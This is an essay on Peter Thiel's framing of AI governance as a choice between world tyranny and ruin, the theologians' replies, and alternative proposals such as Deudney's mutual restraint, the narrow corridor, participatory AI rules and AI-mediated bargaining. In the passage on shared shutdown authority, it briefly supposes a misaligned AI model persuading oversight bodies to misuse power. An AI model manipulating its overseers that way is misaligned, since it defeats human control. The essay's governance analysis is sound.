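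In an interview that the Hoover Institution recorded in October 2024, Thiel discusses two old stories in which the Antichrist wins control of the world, a tale by the Russian philosopher Vladimir Solovyov and a novel by the English priest Robert Hugh Benson. He thinks neither author gives a convincing reason why people submit, but that there has been one since 1945. People who fear that technology could destroy everything may accept a world state that promises to prevent it, so the Antichrist would come to power by talking constantly about Armageddon. Thiel takes the Antichrist's slogan, "peace and safety", from one of St Paul's letters. He sees nothing wrong with either, but thinks people will give up far more for them when the alternative is the end of the world than they would have in 1750.

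Thiel's modern example is Bostrom's case for policing and global governance. Thiel says that to stop dangerous AI everywhere, somebody would have to "monitor every keystroke everywhere". In 2025, according to The New World's *Peter Thiel and the Antichrist*, he told Ross Douthat of the New York Times that people who talk about existential risks should also talk about "another type of a bad singularity", meaning a totalitarian world state.

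The first essay with Wolfe makes the case through fiction. In Alan Moore's comic *Watchmen*, a businessman fakes an alien attack that kills millions of New Yorkers, and the frightened superpowers form a world government. In Eiichiro Oda's manga *One Piece*, a world government has ruled for eight hundred years and suppresses old technology. Thiel and Wolfe prefer Oda because he shows what happens long after people have accepted the bargain. The stories make the feared outcome easier to imagine, but because they are invented, they cannot show how likely it is.

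The second essay, *The Pope and the Antichrist* (First Things, July 2026), is more about ideas than institutions. Thiel and Wolfe suggest that Pope Benedict XVI saw signs of the Antichrist in the theologian Hans Küng, whose "World Ethos" sought a moral consensus among all religions as a condition of world peace. Bostrom counts a world with one self-enforcing moral code as a singleton, but Küng had no means of enforcing his ethic. People can also agree that murder is wrong without agreeing on who should govern them.

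Thiel also believes the danger of a world state deserves more attention than Armageddon, because newspapers discuss Armageddon openly while hardly anybody worries about the Antichrist. Neglect is a reason to study a danger, since the first few researchers may learn a great deal, but it does not make the danger more likely. People also do discuss the political version of this danger, as Bostrom and Caplan did before Thiel.

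### The restrainer and the third way

According to St Paul, a *katechon*, Greek for "that which restrains", holds back the Antichrist. Christians have identified it with the Roman Empire, the Church and lawful government in general. Genealogies of Modernity's *On Not Counting on the Katechon, Part I* reports that Thiel described it to the economist Tyler Cowen as the "restraining force that holds back the totalitarian one-world state". Thiel's main example is the anti-communist alliance of the Cold War.

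A force strong enough to hold back a world state could also create one. Thiel acknowledged this when he told the Hoover Institution that the United States was a natural candidate for both roles. Rodrigo Guerra (2026), in *Peter Thiel and the Politics of the Antichrist*, describes Thiel's restrainer as "always on the verge of becoming the Antichrist itself". Amodei's alliance of democracies has the same weakness.

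Thiel rejects the choice between world government and ruin, which many summaries leave out. He thinks "one world or none" sounds as though it covers every possibility, so people choose one world. "Antichrist or Armageddon" describes the same two outcomes but makes both sound bad, which encourages people to look for an alternative. In their first essay for First Things, he and Wolfe answer "Neither" and hope for a "narrow, third way".

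The new wording can't change which options are available, though it may affect which ones people look for. It also assumes that a world government would be evil, just as the old slogan made it sound good.

Thiel says little about what the third way would be. He told the Hoover Institution that ending world trade was hardly possible, but that countries should negotiate treaties sceptically, preferably through people who don't believe in free trade. He also wants work on dangerous technologies to continue, because he thinks a society without growth would turn nasty and authoritarian as people fought over a fixed amount of wealth. The Great Depression, which helped bring Hitler to power, supports this. Japan is a counterexample, because it has remained a democracy despite very slow growth since the early 1990s.

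In *Corrupting the Katechon*, a reply to both essays, the theologian Douglas Farrow (2026) takes the third way to mean that entrepreneurs keep technology moving too fast for any would-be world government to capture. If so, the third way is mainly a defence against tyranny. Technology moving that fast may also outpace the people designing vaccines and safety tests.

### What the theologians reply

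Thiel gave four lectures on the Antichrist in Rome in March 2026, and several Catholic writers answered him. In *Peter Thiel in Rome*, the Jesuit Antonio Spadaro (2026) objects that Thiel reduces the complex history of Christianity to rigid opposites and ends up distrusting every form of international governance. But Spadaro agrees with Thiel that technology could become an instrument of total control and that a peace can hide injustice.

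In *Pourquoi l’Église de Léon XIV dit non*, an interview with Gressani (2026), Spadaro compares Thiel's argument to a loaded question such as "Have you stopped beating your wife?", which incriminates whoever answers it. If "peace and safety" is the Antichrist's slogan, anyone who proposes a treaty or a safety rule sounds like a dupe or an accomplice. A test that every safety proposal fails cannot distinguish a dangerous proposal from a harmless one. It would be more useful to ask what powers a treaty gives, to whom, and who can take them back.

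Spadaro also reads St Paul differently, as warning people who felt secure and no longer believed they needed saving. On that reading, the verse applies better to someone who says AI poses no danger than to someone who warns of catastrophe.

At the Rome lectures, Thiel put the chance of a third world war well below 20%, a just peace at perhaps 20%, and an "unjust peace", which sacrifices freedom for calm, at 60%. Spadaro thinks an unjust peace is a real problem, and gives the example of Yalta, where the Allies secured stability in Europe by sacrificing its eastern half. Thiel's odds for a just peace show that he does not treat ruin and tyranny as the only outcomes. An unjust peace also need not involve a world state, since Europe after Yalta was divided between two rival blocs.

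Paolo Benanti, a Franciscan who has advised two popes on technology, calls Thiel's theories a "radicalization" of Western values such as individuality and competition, according to Fortune (2026). Diakonos' *Christian or Heretic* summarises a longer essay in which Benanti accuses Thiel of a political heresy. According to that summary, Thiel believes that only a despotic world government can bring salvation. This contradicts the Hoover interview and the first essay, in which Thiel most wants to prevent such a government. Benanti's argument about Palantir, the data-analysis company that Thiel co-founded, is stronger. He argues that institutions that rely on its software gradually accept an order run by a technical elite, which could happen whatever Thiel believes.

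Farrow says the dilemma isn't biblical, because in scripture Armageddon is both the Antichrist's doing and his fate, so the answer to "Antichrist or Armageddon?" could only be "both". Thiel made a similar point in 2024, suggesting that even a well-meaning world state might fail to control AI. The point does not depend on scripture, since a world government might take away people's freedom and still make the mistake that destroys them.

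Other theologians object to the idea of a political restrainer, or katechon. Thiel claims that Christians need one as protection against a world government. In *Desacralize the Katechon, Do Not Create Empires!*, the Austrian theologian Wolfgang Palaver (2025) responds by identifying the restrainer with archaic religion, not with Christianity. Palaver had introduced Thiel to the ideas of Carl Schmitt, a German jurist who joined the Nazis in 1933 and made the katechon a political concept. Palaver's argument is a good reply to Thiel's theology, but a secular reader who fears a world state would still want something to stop it.

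### The charge of self-interest

Thiel's critics also say that he profits from what he recommends. Spadaro argues that international rules on AI and privacy would restrict Palantir, while a divided world full of conflict increases demand for its products. He does not accuse Thiel of conscious bad faith. *Peter Thiel just gave the public its closest look yet* (Nick Lichtenberg, 2026) observes that Thiel's Antichrist closely resembles the people who want to regulate his investments. USC Dornsife adds that Thiel warns against authoritarian systems while profiting from surveillance tools that could enable them.

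The July 2026 essay mentions AI only once, in a list of dangers that worry young people, and makes no argument about regulation. Lichtenberg therefore overstates part of the case when he writes that it portrays the Antichrist as a technocrat who builds regulatory regimes. Thiel makes that connection elsewhere, mostly in his talks and interviews.

The financial interest is real, but a world government that watched everybody could also be profitable, since it would need a great deal of surveillance software and Palantir might sell it. AI companies that warn about catastrophe can also gain if the resulting rules keep out smaller competitors, but that does not make their warnings false.

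Thiel's interests matter more for some of his claims than for others. Readers have to take his estimate of a 60% chance of an unjust peace largely on trust, so his interests are a good reason to discount it. But they can check for themselves whether a treaty on AI amounts to a world government, and the answer doesn't depend on who raised the question. Thiel's work on surveillance may even strengthen his warning, because surveillance tools would make a world tyranny easier to run.

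### The argument in steps

Without the religious language, the argument for a two-way choice has four steps.

1. Unless somebody controls the most dangerous technologies everywhere, those technologies will eventually ruin civilisation.
2. Only a world government could control them everywhere.
3. A world government would be a tyranny.
4. So the world will end in either ruin or tyranny.

The conclusion follows from the first three steps. Russell accepted that only a world government could prevent ruin but hoped it would not remain a tyranny. Thiel thinks it would be a tyranny but still rejects the conclusion, so he must doubt either that uncontrolled technology leads to ruin or that controlling it takes a world government, though he doesn't say which. His hope for new technologies suggests the first doubt, since better defences could make the dangers survivable, but his advice about treaties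 suggests the second.

**Are ruin and global control the only possibilities?** The word "eventually" makes this step persuasive, because even a small risk becomes a near certainty if it stays the same every year for long enough. But if the risk starts at 1% a year and falls by a twentieth each year as defences and institutions improve, the total risk over all future time is only about 18%. Nobody knows whether the risk from AI will fall like this, and it may well rise in the near future. The step therefore needs evidence that defences will fail to catch up. The same reasoning about constant risks applies to a world government, which would have to avoid disastrous mistakes and would-be tyrants for ever.

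A treaty that covers only one technology is not a world government. Control of AI can stay narrow while the most dangerous systems need large data centres, because inspectors can then watch a few thousand buildings instead of billions of computers. Thiel would object that control cannot stay narrow because any computer might be dangerous, and he would be right if somebody could build a catastrophic system on a laptop. Progress in algorithms could remove the need for large data centres, as MIRI's draft treaty acknowledges, so how narrow a treaty could remain depends partly on how long it has to last.

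A narrow treaty that is too weak to threaten anyone's freedom can also be too weak to prevent a disaster. The International Atomic Energy Agency has inspected nuclear sites since the late 1950s without turning into a government, but it could not stop North Korea from building a bomb. North Korea expelled the agency's inspectors, announced in 2003 that it was leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and tested a bomb in 2006.

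Thiel told Douthat that America's drug regulator in effect governs medicines worldwide, because other countries defer to its decisions, and that its nuclear regulator does the same for reactors. A national agency could therefore have global power without a treaty. But this deference is voluntary. Britain, for example, approved the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine in December 2020, nine days before the American regulator did. A country that acted independently under a binding AI treaty might face sanctions or sabotage, so the danger depends more on whether members can refuse to follow the rules than on how widely the rules apply.

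Thiel expects a world government to be a tyranny, mainly because no country would exist outside it, which also worried Bostrom and Caplan. He compares it to East Germany without an exit and expects its taxes to be very high. He also disagrees with the Harvard law professor Adrian Vermeule, who thinks government on a continental or larger scale could be good if it rested on Christian ethics and left each decision to the smallest unit able to make it. Thiel replies that dangers such as nuclear weapons would push too many decisions to the top.

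Being able to leave is a valuable protection, but people who cannot leave may still be able to vote. Americans owe federal income tax even if they move abroad, yet the top rate has fallen from 91% in the 1950s to 37%. The comparison is imperfect, because the United States has to compete with other countries for companies and investment, while a world government would not. Thiel also cites Lord Acton's remark about absolute power, which applies only if the government's power is absolute. These are good reasons to think a world government could become a tyranny, and Caplan's argument about rivals is a reason to think the tyranny might last, but they don't show that it must happen.

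### Three arrangements compared

If ruin is a possible rather than certain result of not having a world government, the choice is between arrangements that each have their own risks of ruin and tyranny. Suppose, for illustration, that dispersed power has a 20% risk of ruin and no risk of world tyranny. Suppose also that central control cuts the risk of ruin to 5% but has a 30% risk of tyranny, and that a third arrangement has a 10% risk of ruin and a 5% risk of tyranny.

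Let *v* be how bad tyranny is compared with ruin, so that *v* = 1 means they are equally bad. The expected loss, in percentage points of the chance of ruin, is 20 for dispersed power, 5 + 30*v* for central control and 10 + 5*v* for the third arrangement.

| How bad tyranny is (*v*) | Dispersed power | Central control | Third arrangement | Smallest loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 20 | 8 | 10.5 | Central control |
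| 0.4 | 20 | 17 | 12 | Third arrangement |
| 1 | 20 | 35 | 15 | Third arrangement |
| 3 | 20 | 95 | 25 | Dispersed power |

Central control beats dispersed power when *v* is below 0.5. The third arrangement beats central control when *v* is above 0.2 and dispersed power when *v* is below 2. Dispersed power wins above 2 only because the example generously assumes it carries no risk of tyranny. If it carried the same 5% risk as the third arrangement, it would lose to the third arrangement at every value of *v*.

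Between the first two arrangements, someone who thinks tyranny is 0.4 times as bad as ruin will choose central control, while someone who thinks tyranny is just as bad as ruin will choose dispersed power. Both would do better with the third arrangement, even if they never agree on how bad tyranny is.

The result depends on the invented risks as well as on *v*. If dispersed power carried only a 5% risk of ruin, it would beat both alternatives whenever tyranny counted as bad at all. Thiel's view of AI is closer to this case. He told Douthat that fears about AI deserve to be taken seriously, but he expected AI to matter about as much as the internet did in the late 1990s. He and people who want global control may therefore disagree more about how dangerous AI is than about the Antichrist. Farrow's answer, "both", would raise the risk of ruin under a world government. If that risk were as high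 as under dispersed power, central control would have no advantage to set against its risk of tyranny.

The example also assumes that the third arrangement is available and would last. Suppose it might collapse before doing any good and leave the world with dispersed power. At *v* = 0.4, it would need at least a 37.5% chance of lasting to be as good a choice as central control that was certain to last. Thiel gives too little detail about his third way for anyone to estimate that chance.

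## Proposals for a third outcome between chaos and tyranny

Other writers have said more than Thiel about alternatives to both world government and ruin. Their proposals can be compared by how each would handle a developer who releases a dangerous system, a race between states or companies, and a group that uses AI to seize power. Central control is strongest against the first two and distributed power against the last, but a third option has to deal with all three.

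### The third attractor and the narrow path

Daniel Schmachtenberger co-founded the Consilience Project, which publishes work on threats to civilisation. He is looking for a "third attractor". In mathematics, an attractor is a state towards which a system tends to move, as a marble in a bowl rolls to the bottom. Schmachtenberger thinks technology increases people's destructive and creative powers together. According to the Consilience Project's *In Search of the Third Attractor Part 1*, the two most likely results are a chaotic breakdown and the oppressive control systems that people would build in response.

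The P2P Foundation's *Daniel Schmachtenberger on the Three Civilizational Attractors and the Metacrisis* includes a summary of this argument by the writer Benjamin Life. He is most unsettled by the claim that the obvious cure for chaos leads to tyranny, and vice versa. People build surveillance systems because they fear disorder, or remove the controls that prevent disorder because they fear surveillance.

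This is true of remedies that only shift power, such as the restrictions on access to AI that worry Barak. Other remedies reduce both dangers. Clean indoor air slows a pandemic without enabling surveillance, and legal protection for whistleblowers makes it harder to hide a skipped safety test or a planned coup. Preventing one failure therefore doesn't have to make the other more likely, although there may be too few remedies of this kind to prevent both.

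Schmachtenberger's alternative is a participatory civilisation that grows stronger under stress and spreads ability and wisdom widely. He devotes a chapter of *In Search of the Third Attractor (part 2)* (2022) to why benevolent dictatorship does not work. His proposal describes a good outcome, but not what a government should do when a company is about to release a model that can design viruses, or when a rival is close to superintelligence. Life admits that "naming the basin is not the same as living there", and thinks people would have to change how change happens. That would probably take longer than passing a law, and some forecasters expect superintelligence within a few years.

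Tristan Harris, a co-founder of the Center for Humane Technology, described a similar choice in a TED talk in April 2025. *The Narrow Path* (Harris, 2025) calls one direction "Let It Rip", in which every business, laboratory and teenager would get the latest AI. This would probably lead to chaos, with more fraud, hacking and dangerous biology. The other direction is "Lock It Down", in which a few trusted companies or states would keep AI to themselves, which would probably lead to dystopia. Harris wants a narrow path between them, where power is matched with responsibility at every level.

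Harris proposes making developers liable for harmful products and restricting manipulative AI companions for children, both to prevent chaos. To prevent dystopia, he would campaign against pervasive surveillance and protect whistleblowers in AI companies. He presents these as basic first steps, and they are small compared with the dangers he describes.

Harris's remedy for a race is shared clarity. He argues that if everyone knew that everyone else also considered the present course insane, the rational choice would be to look for another one together. Whether this works depends on how much a country expects to gain by racing alone. Suppose two countries each value mutual restraint at 4, a mutual race at 2, and holding back while the other races at 0. If racing alone is worth 3, each country does better to hold back whenever it is more than two-thirds sure that the other will. Shared clarity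 could create that confidence. If racing alone is worth 5, each country does better to race whatever the other does. Harris would then have to persuade leaders that winning is dangerous too, which would lower the 5. He does argue this, because he thinks nobody can reliably control AI.

Harris credits the United States and China with coordinating to prevent the editing of human embryos for reproduction, and he cites this as one precedent. In 2018, however, the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twins whose genes he had edited. A court sentenced him to three years in prison, and very few scientists have openly followed him. The shared norm has worked well for embryo editing because a single violation affects a few people, but it would not be enough for a technology with which a single violation could kill millions.

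In *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?* (2024), Michael Nielsen defines a "recipe for ruin" as a cheap and simple recipe that a small group with ordinary education and resources could follow to do catastrophic damage. Nobody knows of one today, but he thinks people will probably discover some under present institutions, and sooner if they build superintelligence. He also worries about "dominant" recipes, which would be extremely hard to defend against no matter what else people had invented. If dominant recipes exist, any third option must either include some power to stop people from finding or using them, or accept the risk that somebody will.

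### Deudney's order of mutual restraint

The political scientist Daniel Deudney has developed a more detailed alternative to chaos and tyranny, called "republican security theory" after the tradition of the ancient republics. His main claim is that people are secure only if they avoid both anarchy and hierarchy, because unrestrained violence can come from their neighbours or their own rulers. New technology enlarges the area over which people must avoid both. States on different continents once had little reason to fear each other, but missiles can now cross an ocean in about half an hour.

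Deudney calls an order that avoids both chaos and tyranny a "negarchy". Inoguchi (2008), in a review of Deudney's book *Bounding Power*, explains that mutual restraints create order in a negarchy, while subordination creates it in a hierarchy. In *The Philadelphian system* (1995), Deudney's example is the American union between 1787 and 1861. The union had no monopoly on legitimate violence, so it was not an ordinary state, but its member states had too little autonomy to be independent countries. Each state kept a militia and had equal votes in the Senate. The president commanded the armed forces, but Congress held much of the power over war.

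The union could still act against people who broke its laws. When farmers in western Pennsylvania violently resisted a federal tax on whiskey in 1794, George Washington assembled about 13,000 militiamen from four states. He could do this only because the states cooperated. Eight years earlier, the Massachusetts militia had refused to suppress a rebellion of debtors.

A similar arrangement for AI might have an international body that licensed dangerous projects and could prosecute a reckless developer, but had to borrow police and soldiers from its members, so its leaders could not easily seize power. Members would give up separate superintelligence projects and inspect one another, which would remove much of the reason to race. Deudney's 1995 article suggests lessons for nuclear weapons and the European Union, so applying it to AI is an inference. But several proposals already include similar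 restraints, such as Buterin's chips that need signatures from three bodies and Forethought's plan to divide a model's weights among governments.

Shared control can reduce both the risk of tyranny and the risk of inaction. Suppose five bodies control an emergency power to shut down data centres. Each has a 10% chance of wanting to misuse the power and a 10% chance of refusing to use it when needed. The figures in the table hold if the bodies decide independently.

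| Whose consent is needed | Chance of misuse | Chance that a necessary shutdown fails |
|---|---|---|
| Only one body exists | 10% | 10% |
| Any one of the five | 41% | 0.001% |
| Any three of the five | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| All five | 0.001% | 41% |

Requiring three of the five bodies to agree makes both failures less than a tenth as likely as they would be with a single authority. A third option can therefore be safer than either extreme on both counts. But this depends on the bodies making their mistakes independently. If all five took advice from the same AI model, and that model had a 5% chance of being misaligned and persuading them to misuse the power, the chance of misuse would be at least 5%. The bodies would also need time to consult one another, which they might not have in an intelligence explosion.

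Deudney's example has serious flaws as a model. The union lasted 74 years and then broke down in a civil war that killed at least 620,000 soldiers. It also protected slavery, because the restraints that stopped the centre from oppressing the states also stopped it from freeing enslaved people. An AI union with similar restraints might be unable to help citizens whose own government used AI against them. The founders also never made clear whether a state could leave, a question governments would have to settle in any agreement on AI.

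Inoguchi mainly objects that Deudney does not explain how the world could reach such an order without a great deal of the violence and hierarchy the theory is meant to avoid. He asks, for example, how anyone would persuade nuclear states to give up their weapons. Deudney himself says that the American union was partly due to the circumstances of its time and place. The thirteen states had just fought a war on the same side and still feared foreign invasion. The United States and China are each other's main rivals, so they would need some other reason to unite, such as a shared fear of superintelligence.

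### Keeping state and society in balance

Deudney's theory is mainly about relations between governments. The economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson apply a similar idea within a country in *The Narrow Corridor* (2019). They argue that people are free only where a strong state faces an equally strong society. They call the state Leviathan, after Thomas Hobbes's book about sovereign power. A "despotic Leviathan" overpowers society, while an "absent Leviathan" is too weak to keep order or protect rights. The "shackled Leviathan", in the corridor between them, is strong but answers to its citizens. State and society must keep growing stronger together, like the Red Queen in *Through the Looking-Glass*, who must run to stay in the same place.

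*Mapping the Narrow Corridor with Large Language Models* (2026) uses a language model to estimate how strong the state and society have been in different countries. The Democratic Republic of the Congo scores about 3.2 for both by 2019, which is balanced but too weak for the corridor. China leaves the corridor towards despotism after 1949, and Iran after 1979, while Britain stays inside it throughout. These results largely match the book's classifications, but they only weakly confirm its theory because the model may have learned those classifications from the book.

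Bullock, Hammond and Krier (2025), in *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies*, argue that AGI could push a country out of the corridor between chaos and tyranny in either direction. A state could become despotic by enforcing its existing laws perfectly. In 2022 an American regulator made Tesla recall driving software that rolled slowly through stop signs, as human drivers often do at empty junctions. Police officers usually overlook this, but software makes every violation visible. If AI made all behaviour this visible, people would have to live under rules that legislators never expected to be fully enforced.

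The state could also become too weak. Individuals and companies could use AI to create false identities and financial structures that officials cannot understand, and billions of AI agents might do more than any regulator could follow. Good AI would not automatically help the state keep up. Bullock and colleagues describe a fraud-detection model that identified fake companies. Inspectors confirmed that the companies did not exist, but the tax department was slow to act because it had no clear procedure.

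To keep countries in the corridor, Bullock and colleagues recommend technologies that protect privacy, human oversight of AI officials, and laws for private users of AGI, including competition rules. They also suggest governments rehearse possible failures. These measures could help national authorities stop a reckless developer, and would make it harder for an official to seize power through automated agencies. They do much less about a race between countries. Two countries could both be in the corridor and still race to superintelligence, and fear of losing would give each government a reason to escape its own restraints.

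A deeper difficulty is where society's strength would come from. Bullock and colleagues cite research suggesting that factory employment helped democracy because large numbers of industrial workers could protest together and were hard to suppress. Workers replaced by AI would lose that power, as Kulveit and colleagues fear.

Bullock and colleagues suggest that citizens could use AI too, including "digital twins" that learn a person's political views and represent them in many decisions. They think it might be reasonable to rely on a twin that was right 99% of the time. But if the twins all came from the same model, they might make the same mistake. A vote that would otherwise split 50.5% to 49.5% would be reversed if the twins of 1% of voters wrongly switched to the losing side. Twins also give a government better information about what people want, but they do not give people a way to make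 the government act on it, as workers could by striking.

### Wider participation

The Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit that develops new methods of collective decision-making, describes three poles instead of two: safety, participation and progress. It argues that people who try to govern powerful technologies usually sacrifice one to get the other two.

| Failure | What people give up | Example |
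|---|---|---|
| Capitalist acceleration | Safety | Start-ups that build AGI or edit pathogens with little oversight |
| Authoritarian technocracy | Participation | The global surveillance in Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis |
| Shared stagnation | Progress | Direct democracy combined with a halt to investment in technology |

The organisation calls this a trilemma but hopes to find a "fourth path" with all three benefits. It therefore thinks the choice is mostly false and that people accept it because of their preconceptions. Some of the conflicts are real, however. If biologists found a recipe for ruin, they could not hold a public debate about whether to suppress it without revealing it. The fourth path is more promising for decisions that people can safely discuss publicly.

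One of its favoured tools is Pol.is, a website where people submit short statements and vote on one another's. The software groups people who vote alike and looks for statements that different groups support. Suppose one group contains 60% of the participants and another contains 40%. A statement supported by 95% of the larger group and 8% of the smaller one would get about 60% of all votes, as would a statement supported by 60% of each group. An ordinary vote would treat the two as nearly equal, but Pol.is would highlight the second because most people in both groups support it.

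*Plurality* (2024), by the economist Glen Weyl, Taiwan's former digital minister Audrey Tang and many volunteers, sets out a political philosophy in which technology helps people cooperate while preserving their differences. It rejects both rule by experts with powerful AI and a libertarian world of individuals trading with one another. In 2024 Taiwan's digital ministry sent text messages to about 200,000 random telephone numbers and chose roughly 450 volunteers who resembled the population. They met online in small groups to discuss advertisements that used faked videos of celebrities to swindle people. Their proposals, including a duty to verify who pays for an advertisement, contributed to a law that Taiwan passed that July.

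In 2023 the Collective Intelligence Project and Anthropic asked about 1,000 American adults what rules a chatbot should follow. The participants resembled the population in age, gender, income and region. They contributed 1,127 statements through Pol.is and cast 38,252 votes, and the researchers turned the statements with broad support into a list of principles. About half the ideas overlapped with principles Anthropic had written itself. Anthropic then trained one model on the public's principles and another on its own. The two did about equally well on tests of language and mathematics, and the public's model showed less bias across nine social categories.

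The trial is good evidence that ordinary people can write usable rules for an AI system without making it less capable, but much weaker evidence that participation could prevent a catastrophe. Anthropic chose the question, helped turn the answers into principles and was free to ignore the result. Participants decided how a chatbot should behave, but had no say in whether the company should build more powerful ones. They also came from a country with about 4% of the world's people.

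The organisation recognises some of these limits in *A Roadmap to Democratic AI*, which concedes that collective intelligence is hard to improve as fast as artificial intelligence. The Mozilla Data Collective's more recent *Collective Intelligence Project* page adds that oversight exists in principle "but usable leverage remains limited". An assembly could stop a reckless developer only if a government enforced its decision, as Taiwan's did. Assemblies in rival countries could help against a race if they reached the same conclusions, but their governments would still have to trust one another.

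A November 2023 essay in Imagining the Digital Future estimates a more than 95% chance of a dystopian 2040 if present efforts continue. It suggests the chance could fall to as little as 10% if people spent one-tenth as much on improving democracy as on advancing AI, and also worked on safety and international agreements. The essay gives no calculation for either estimate. Democratic participation alone would not produce the international agreements the essay includes in its remedy.

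### Who decides which dangers justify exceptional powers

Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp, who worked at Oxford and Cambridge institutes that study catastrophic risks, think their field's narrowness affects which remedies it proposes. In *Democratising Risk* (2021), they criticise what they call the "techno-utopian approach", which combines three beliefs: that technology could create better, posthuman forms of life, that morality requires as much total well-being as possible, and that effects on the distant future can outweigh the interests of people alive now.

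These beliefs affect what counts as a catastrophe. Bostrom counts permanent stagnation as an existential catastrophe, so his definitions include a future in which people live sustainably and fairly for a billion years without major technological progress. Cremer and Kemp doubt that many people would class such a future with extinction. They also note that fewer than a quarter of philosophers in one survey favoured consequentialism, the broader family of theories that includes this kind of morality.

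The beliefs also affect how much people might sacrifice for safety. One of the lower estimates Cremer and Kemp cite is that 10^16 people could live in the future if humanity stays on Earth. Reducing the risk of extinction by one in a million would then save ten billion lives on average, and almost any restriction on liberty could seem worthwhile. If only the eight billion people now alive count, the average is 8,000 lives, which is still important but easier to weigh against other things.

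Cremer and Kemp worry that governments could use such reasoning to justify dangerous emergency measures. They call for researchers to study extinction separately from the question of what an ideal future would be, to use a wider range of methods, and to let democratic deliberation shape their policies. In a later version (2024), they add that the approach aligns with the interests of elites who are contributing to the risk.

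Defenders reply that a small group may specialise in a neglected problem without imposing its morality on anyone, because people with other views dominate most other fields. This reply is a good defence of research but a weaker defence of policies that would bind everyone. Another reply is that the case for strong measures does not need a techno-utopian morality. Reducing the risk of extinction by one percentage point would save 80 million present lives on average, so someone who cares only about people alive today might accept severe restrictions if the danger were large and the restrictions worked.

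Some people in the field also oppose central control. Bostrom co-edited the book in which Caplan warned against world government, and many people who fear extinction from AI also fear coups. Cremer and Kemp's criticism therefore applies to some works much more than others. It is strongest against arguments that multiply a tiny change in risk by an enormous number of future lives, and weaker against the view that AI has a 10% chance of killing everybody within decades.

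Cremer questioned how open the field is to criticism. In *Democratising Risk—or how EA deals with critics*, she wrote that she and Kemp lost friends, collaborators and mentors over their paper, and that people had disagreed over whether funders might withdraw support. Donors in the effective altruism (EA) movement finance much of this research. Her account gives one side of the dispute, but it is a reason to check whether a field with few funders has considered enough alternatives.

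### Bargaining with the help of AI

Other proposals rely less on public decisions and more on private agreements. Séb Krier, one of the critics of *AI 2040*, suggests in *Coasean Bargaining at Scale* that AI agents could negotiate on people's behalf. He starts from the economist Ronald Coase's argument that people could settle many conflicts themselves if bargaining were cheap. A factory could pay its neighbours to accept some smoke, or they could pay it to emit less. In practice, finding everyone affected, negotiating with them and enforcing the deal costs too much, so governments make general rules instead.

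Krier imagines that everybody has an AI agent that knows their preferences and can negotiate in a fraction of a second. If a delivery company could save $6 by driving down a street, and 40 households would each accept 10 cents for the fumes, the agents would agree on a price between $4 and $6. If each household wanted 20 cents, the total would be $8 and the truck would take another route. The agent of a family whose child has asthma could ask for more. Nobody could arrange this today, because the negotiation would cost far more than $6.

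When a developer needs everyone's consent, owners might hold out for an absurd price. To prevent this, Krier would let neighbours make one joint offer based on the lowest price each would privately accept, and tax people on the value they claim for their property. Someone who claimed $10 million to block a building would have to pay tax on $10 million. Government would still have to decide who holds the rights at the start, since it matters whether a factory must buy the right to pollute or its neighbours must buy clean air.

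Krier concedes that bargaining does not work against catastrophe. A terrorist who wants to release a virus does not want payment instead, and nobody can compensate people for their own extinction. Krier therefore leaves recipes for ruin to the state, along with courts, criminal law and basic rights. This clearly addresses the problem of a reckless developer, but it is the ordinary answer that governments should forbid dangerous acts. It also works only within a country, because no world state exists to forbid such acts everywhere. Krier suggests only that agents might one day help with disputes between states.

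Krier also discusses a difficulty that Acemoglu calls the political Coase theorem. A ruler can promise not to abuse power, but nobody above the ruler can enforce the promise. Krier hopes that automated audits and public records would make corruption harder to hide. These measures would help while courts and voters could still punish a corrupt ruler, but not after somebody had seized control of the army.

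In a comment that the Cosmos Institute published, one reader of the essay fears that people with better agents could cheat the payment system or bribe its enforcers. *The Coasean Singularity*, an economics chapter on such markets, also expects results to depend on how capable the agents are. Krier suggests vouchers so that poor people can afford an agent, but a basic agent might still lose to a much better one. Another reader points out that the effort a transaction takes can be useful. Employers learned something from the effort applicants put into a cover letter, and learn less now that AI can write hundreds.

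Researchers have begun to test the idea on a small scale. The Cosmos Institute's *Coasean bargaining in the real world* describes an experiment in which an agent will introduce people at an event to one another, propose dinners and negotiate community decisions. In Britain, Obadia (2026) has set out a research programme on agents that negotiate and verify agreements for people. These trials could show whether agents represent their users faithfully, but not whether rival governments would keep a bargain about superintelligence, where the stakes are much higher.

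### Gains large enough to share

Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his early work on nanotechnology, has a proposal that applies more directly to rivals. He calls an agreement "Paretotopian" if it would leave all the main parties far better off than they are now. The name refers to what economists call a Pareto improvement, a change that helps somebody and harms nobody. Drexler argues that advanced AI could create so much wealth that fighting for a larger share would make little sense. Each side would gain enormously from a fair division and could lose everything in a fight.

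A simple model shows how the size of the gain matters. Suppose two equally rich countries can divide the benefits of AI equally, or one of them can try to take everything. To favour the attempt, assume that it always succeeds unless some accident or war leaves the country no richer than today. Suppose also that every doubling of wealth is equally valuable to the country. If *G* is how many times richer the agreement would make it, the attempt is worthwhile only if the risk of failure is below

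log 2 / log 2*G*.

If AI increased wealth by half, the country would accept a risk of up to 63% to get everything. If AI made both countries a hundred times richer, it would accept only 13%, and if AI made them a thousand times richer, 9%. Once a country is a thousand times richer, doubling its wealth adds little compared with what it could lose. If failure might also mean extinction, the country would accept even less risk.

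This could weaken the motive to race without requiring a world government. But a leader who thought the risk was only 5% would still race, even for a thousandfold gain. The model also assumes that countries want wealth. A government that mainly wants to be stronger than its rival gains just as much from a larger share of power, however rich both become. Plan A limits robots and factories partly because its writers expect governments to worry about relative strength.

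Like the other bargains between rivals, a Paretotopian agreement might not bind a country that already had a decisive strategic advantage. Drexler's argument gives governments a reason to sign before they know who will win, but they would need inspections and some form of mutual restraint to keep the agreement in force. An agreement among rivals would also not stop a terrorist who wanted no share of the wealth.

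### Which proposals have a mechanism

Critics of both Schmachtenberger and Harris could object that a third option is harder to build than to name. A proposal that includes no means of stopping people cannot restrain a reckless developer, but adding those means may create the central control the proposal was supposed to avoid. The table shows what each proposal offers.

| Proposal | Against a reckless developer | Against a race | Against a seizure of power |
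|---|---|---|---|
| Third attractor | Nothing specific | Nothing specific | Widely shared abilities |
| Narrow path | Legal liability | Shared clarity about the danger | Whistleblowers and limits on surveillance |
| Mutual restraint | Common laws, which members enforce | Inspection and an end to separate projects | Vetoes and divided forces |
| Narrow corridor | National regulation | Little | Human oversight and citizens with their own AI |
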